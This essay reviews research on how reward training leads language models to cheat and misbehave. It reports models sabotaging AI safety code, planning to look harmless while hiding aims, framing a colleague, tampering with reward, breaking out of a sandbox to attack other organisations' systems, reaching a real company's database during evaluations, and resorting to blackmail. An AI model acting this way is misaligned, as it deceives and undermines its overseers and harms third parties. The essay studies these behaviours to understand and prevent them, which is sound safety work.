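Predictions can serve as rewards, as they did when Meta trained AdLlama on predicted clicks, but they tend to fail where a model relies on them most. Suppose the true quality of candidate materials and the errors in the predictions both have a standard deviation of 1. Out of 1,000 candidates, the one with the highest predicted score will average about 4.6 on the prediction but only 2.3 in reality, because the search favours candidates whose predictions overestimate their quality. That is still much better than a random choice, which averages 0. But a model that trains against the predictor for long enough can learn to exploit its errors, as AdLlama did.

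A developer can limit this damage by repeatedly testing the model's top candidates in the laboratory and retraining the predictor on the results. The developer then uses the laboratory mainly to correct the predictor and scores few attempts there directly. With the sandboxes and laboratory in the table, a developer could measure about one attempt in 3,600, and the predictor would supply the rewards for the rest.

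## What cheating in closed coding environments did to a model's behaviour

The best-known experiment in which reward training led to widespread misconduct used only coding tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic describe it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The misconduct arose without the rewards for real-world consequences that, according to an older argument, lead models to seek money and influence. Seeking money and influence would be more serious than exploiting a predictor's errors, which may only lead a model to recommend a poor material. If that argument is right, a reward based on sales should be riskier than one based on passing tests.

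### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model knowledge of several ways to cheat, either by training it on synthetic documents that described the cheats or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these cheats. A successful cheat earned the same reward as an honest solution.

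The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its behaviour on six tests of misconduct outside the training tasks also worsened at about the time it began cheating regularly, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in these ways. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included a plan to look harmless while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with people who had malicious plans.

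As in DeepSeek's coding tasks, the reward came from a check inside a resettable sandbox, and no customer, user or market affected the score. Harmful behaviour can therefore spread from a closed environment even when no reward depends on real-world outcomes.

Preventing the cheating also prevented the other misconduct. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks, while more varied safety training helped in both. Another remedy was inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

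The effect of inoculation prompting suggests that the misconduct developed because pretraining text links cheating with dishonest people. Rewarding a forbidden cheat would then make other dishonest behaviour more likely too, while a permitted cheat doesn't have the same associations. If the misconduct had instead developed because influence helps a model pass tests, permission to cheat should have made little difference, since the tasks and rewards were unchanged.

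The experiment is weaker evidence of a drive for power. Most of the misconduct gave the model nothing it could use, and sabotaging a research project is different from gathering resources for a goal. The researchers had also given the model knowledge of the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them on its own.

However, ordinary training can supply that knowledge by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models trained to imitate examples learned to cheat when as few as 1% of the examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Current agents also cheat often in normal use, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

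### Repeating the experiment with open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They found that the models often learned to cheat but did not consistently go on to other misconduct.

One test comes close to measuring a drive for influence. The model assists a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can then frame a colleague. The table gives results for some of the models that learned to cheat.

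| Model | Source of its knowledge of the cheats | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| OLMo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| OLMo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| OLMo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |

One test, framing a colleague, accounts for about 84% of the highest average, and without it the same model would average 2.4%. The two OLMo 7B runs also differ a good deal, and a copy of that model trained without any opportunity to cheat drifted slightly towards misconduct too. The GPT-OSS models didn't learn to cheat from documents. These results suggest that cheating can make a model more willing to harm someone for influence, but they don't show how often this would happen in another developer's training.

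Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored worse on a combined measure of misconduct, while those whose prompt permitted cheating scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such permission, so whether it helps may depend on the model or the training.

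Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model advance permission to cheat. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended that view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained to cheat without the documents.

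Documents could, however, create a new link. When a different set of documents described cheaters as people who judge actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat began to reason about ethical questions that way. Cheating had no such effect without the documents. This supports the idea that what a model learns from cheating depends on what its earlier training has linked with cheating. It also suggests that long-established links are hard to replace.

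### From cheating to pursuing a high score

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* describes a larger experiment from 2026, in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks.

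The model's misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 experiment. Its reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader, and it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or no reward for misconduct. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode.

Cohen and colleagues' ideal agent has the same limited aim, but it is safe because it works in a sealed room. In the simulated exercises, the answer key was outside the sandbox, so access to other people's systems could raise the score. Rewarding a model for answers that pass a check can therefore give it a reason to gain such access if the environment has a way out, even if the model has no goal that lasts beyond the task.

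A model can come to favour its grader without being deliberately trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards so that they conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The models often did what they believed the grader rewards, and this tendency grew over the run. Training GPT-OSS 120B to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

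OpenAI notes that a model may seek its grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as future influence. The two motives can produce the same behaviour in training. A model with the first motive would stop seeking approval once its score was final, while a model with the second might then use the trust it had gained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are plausible and carry different risks.

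### How longer tasks make resources useful

Simple arithmetic illustrates the case for worrying about long tasks. Suppose an agent produces one unit of useful work per step, but can first spend 10 steps gaining extra computing power or access that makes every later step 20% more productive.

| Steps in the task | Work done without the extra resources | Work done with them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 20 × 1.2 = 24 |
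| 60 | 60 | 50 × 1.2 = 60 |
| 200 | 200 | 190 × 1.2 = 228 |

If the reward rises with the work done, training would discourage the detour on a 30-step task and reinforce it on a 200-step task. This holds whether the reward comes from a file of answers or from sales. Training with real consequences adds to the concern because the useful resources are real money and influence over real people, which no one can take back by resetting the environment.

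Anthropic describes four similar incidents in security evaluations of Claude models. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information, and an error left them connected to the real internet. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 did not need to make a profit for its task, but it looked for money to pay for something it needed to open an account. It eventually gained access to a real company's database.

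The incidents happened during evaluations, so they don't show that a reward had reinforced the search for money. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and no single cause of the incidents in the models' training. The models' reasoning was sometimes biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation, but this bias did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs Anthropic examined.

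*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its ROME agent, confirms that during training the agent took unrequested actions that went beyond its task and outside its sandbox. The tasks didn't require these actions, so it is unclear whether they ever raised the reward. If they didn't, they are evidence of poor control but not of a learned strategy for gaining resources.

### Why resets and narrow graders may discourage it

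A model in a copied shop loses everything it has acquired when the episode ends, so money helps its score only if it can use it before then. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results. Goals that reach beyond this period need another explanation, such as a habit that generalises from training or a model behaving well now to gain influence later.

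Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, argue that a grader for mathematics or code gives little direct reason to seek resources or avoid being shut down. They tested 16 saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 76 prompts that invite such behaviour:

| Stage of training | Responses showing power-seeking or deceptive reasoning |
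|---|---|
| After learning by imitation | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning with checked answers | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Between the first and last stages, 13 responses changed from showing such reasoning to not showing it, and three changed the other way. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter version also improved, from 35.5% to 22.4%. These results don't fit a simple theory in which all reward training increases power-seeking.

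The peak at step 200 is less certain, because the two language models used as judges agreed on only 55% of the responses there. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so if later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some may have reached that limit before describing what they would do. The test measures what the model writes, and the model might act differently when it has tools.

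*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents with tools on realistic, low-stakes tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful. It found the relevant behaviour in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. That rate is low, but a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about 500 cases. The agents had already been through their developers' full training, so the study can't separate the effects of rewards from those of safety training.

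Safety training can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of attempts at one test, whereas every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards had scored zero. Anthropic had changed its safety training in the meantime. *Teaching Claude Why* also warns that training directly on situations like those in a test can suppress bad behaviour there without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict the misconduct in the four security incidents. However, adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

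### Experiments that vary the horizon or the reward

Researchers have begun to change the horizon directly. *MONA* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a short-sighted version. An ordinary agent learns to maximise

reward now + *γ* × next reward + *γ*² × the reward after that, and so on

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The short-sighted agent has *γ* = 0, so later rewards don't reinforce its current action. To keep it from acting foolishly, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look likely to help in the long run.

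In one experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, because its program could pass them more easily. The short-sighted version removed this incentive, since the reward for passing the tests no longer reinforced how the model had written them. The same change should discourage an agent from gathering money in one step to use in another, unless the overseer approves. But the overseer judges each action before its consequences are known, and Silver and Sutton want to stop relying on this kind of human prejudgement.

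A longer horizon can also make an agent better at its job. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses simulated businesses that have to reorder stock. Optimising a score for individual orders raised the daily score but lowered profit over 90 days, because each day's orders affect later ones through delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared supply of cash. An agent rewarded for the 90-day profit has reason to conserve cash, which is sensible management. The published results concern profit, so they don't show whether such an agent would also take cash it had no right to.

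El and Zou trained models on rewards from different simulated audiences. Deception increased most on social media, where a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Misleading an audience is one way to gain influence, but the experiment didn't test whether the models sought resources for later use. It also had no comparison group trained on checked answers.

A more direct test, which none of these experiments included, would train two copies of a model in the same simulated shop, for the same number of steps, with no opportunity to cheat. Researchers would reward one copy for matching correct figures and the other for simulated sales. They would then give both a new task with an easy chance to gain unauthorised access. If the copy trained on sales took that chance more often, that would support the older argument. Repeating the comparison with tasks of 30 and 300 steps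 would show how much task length matters.
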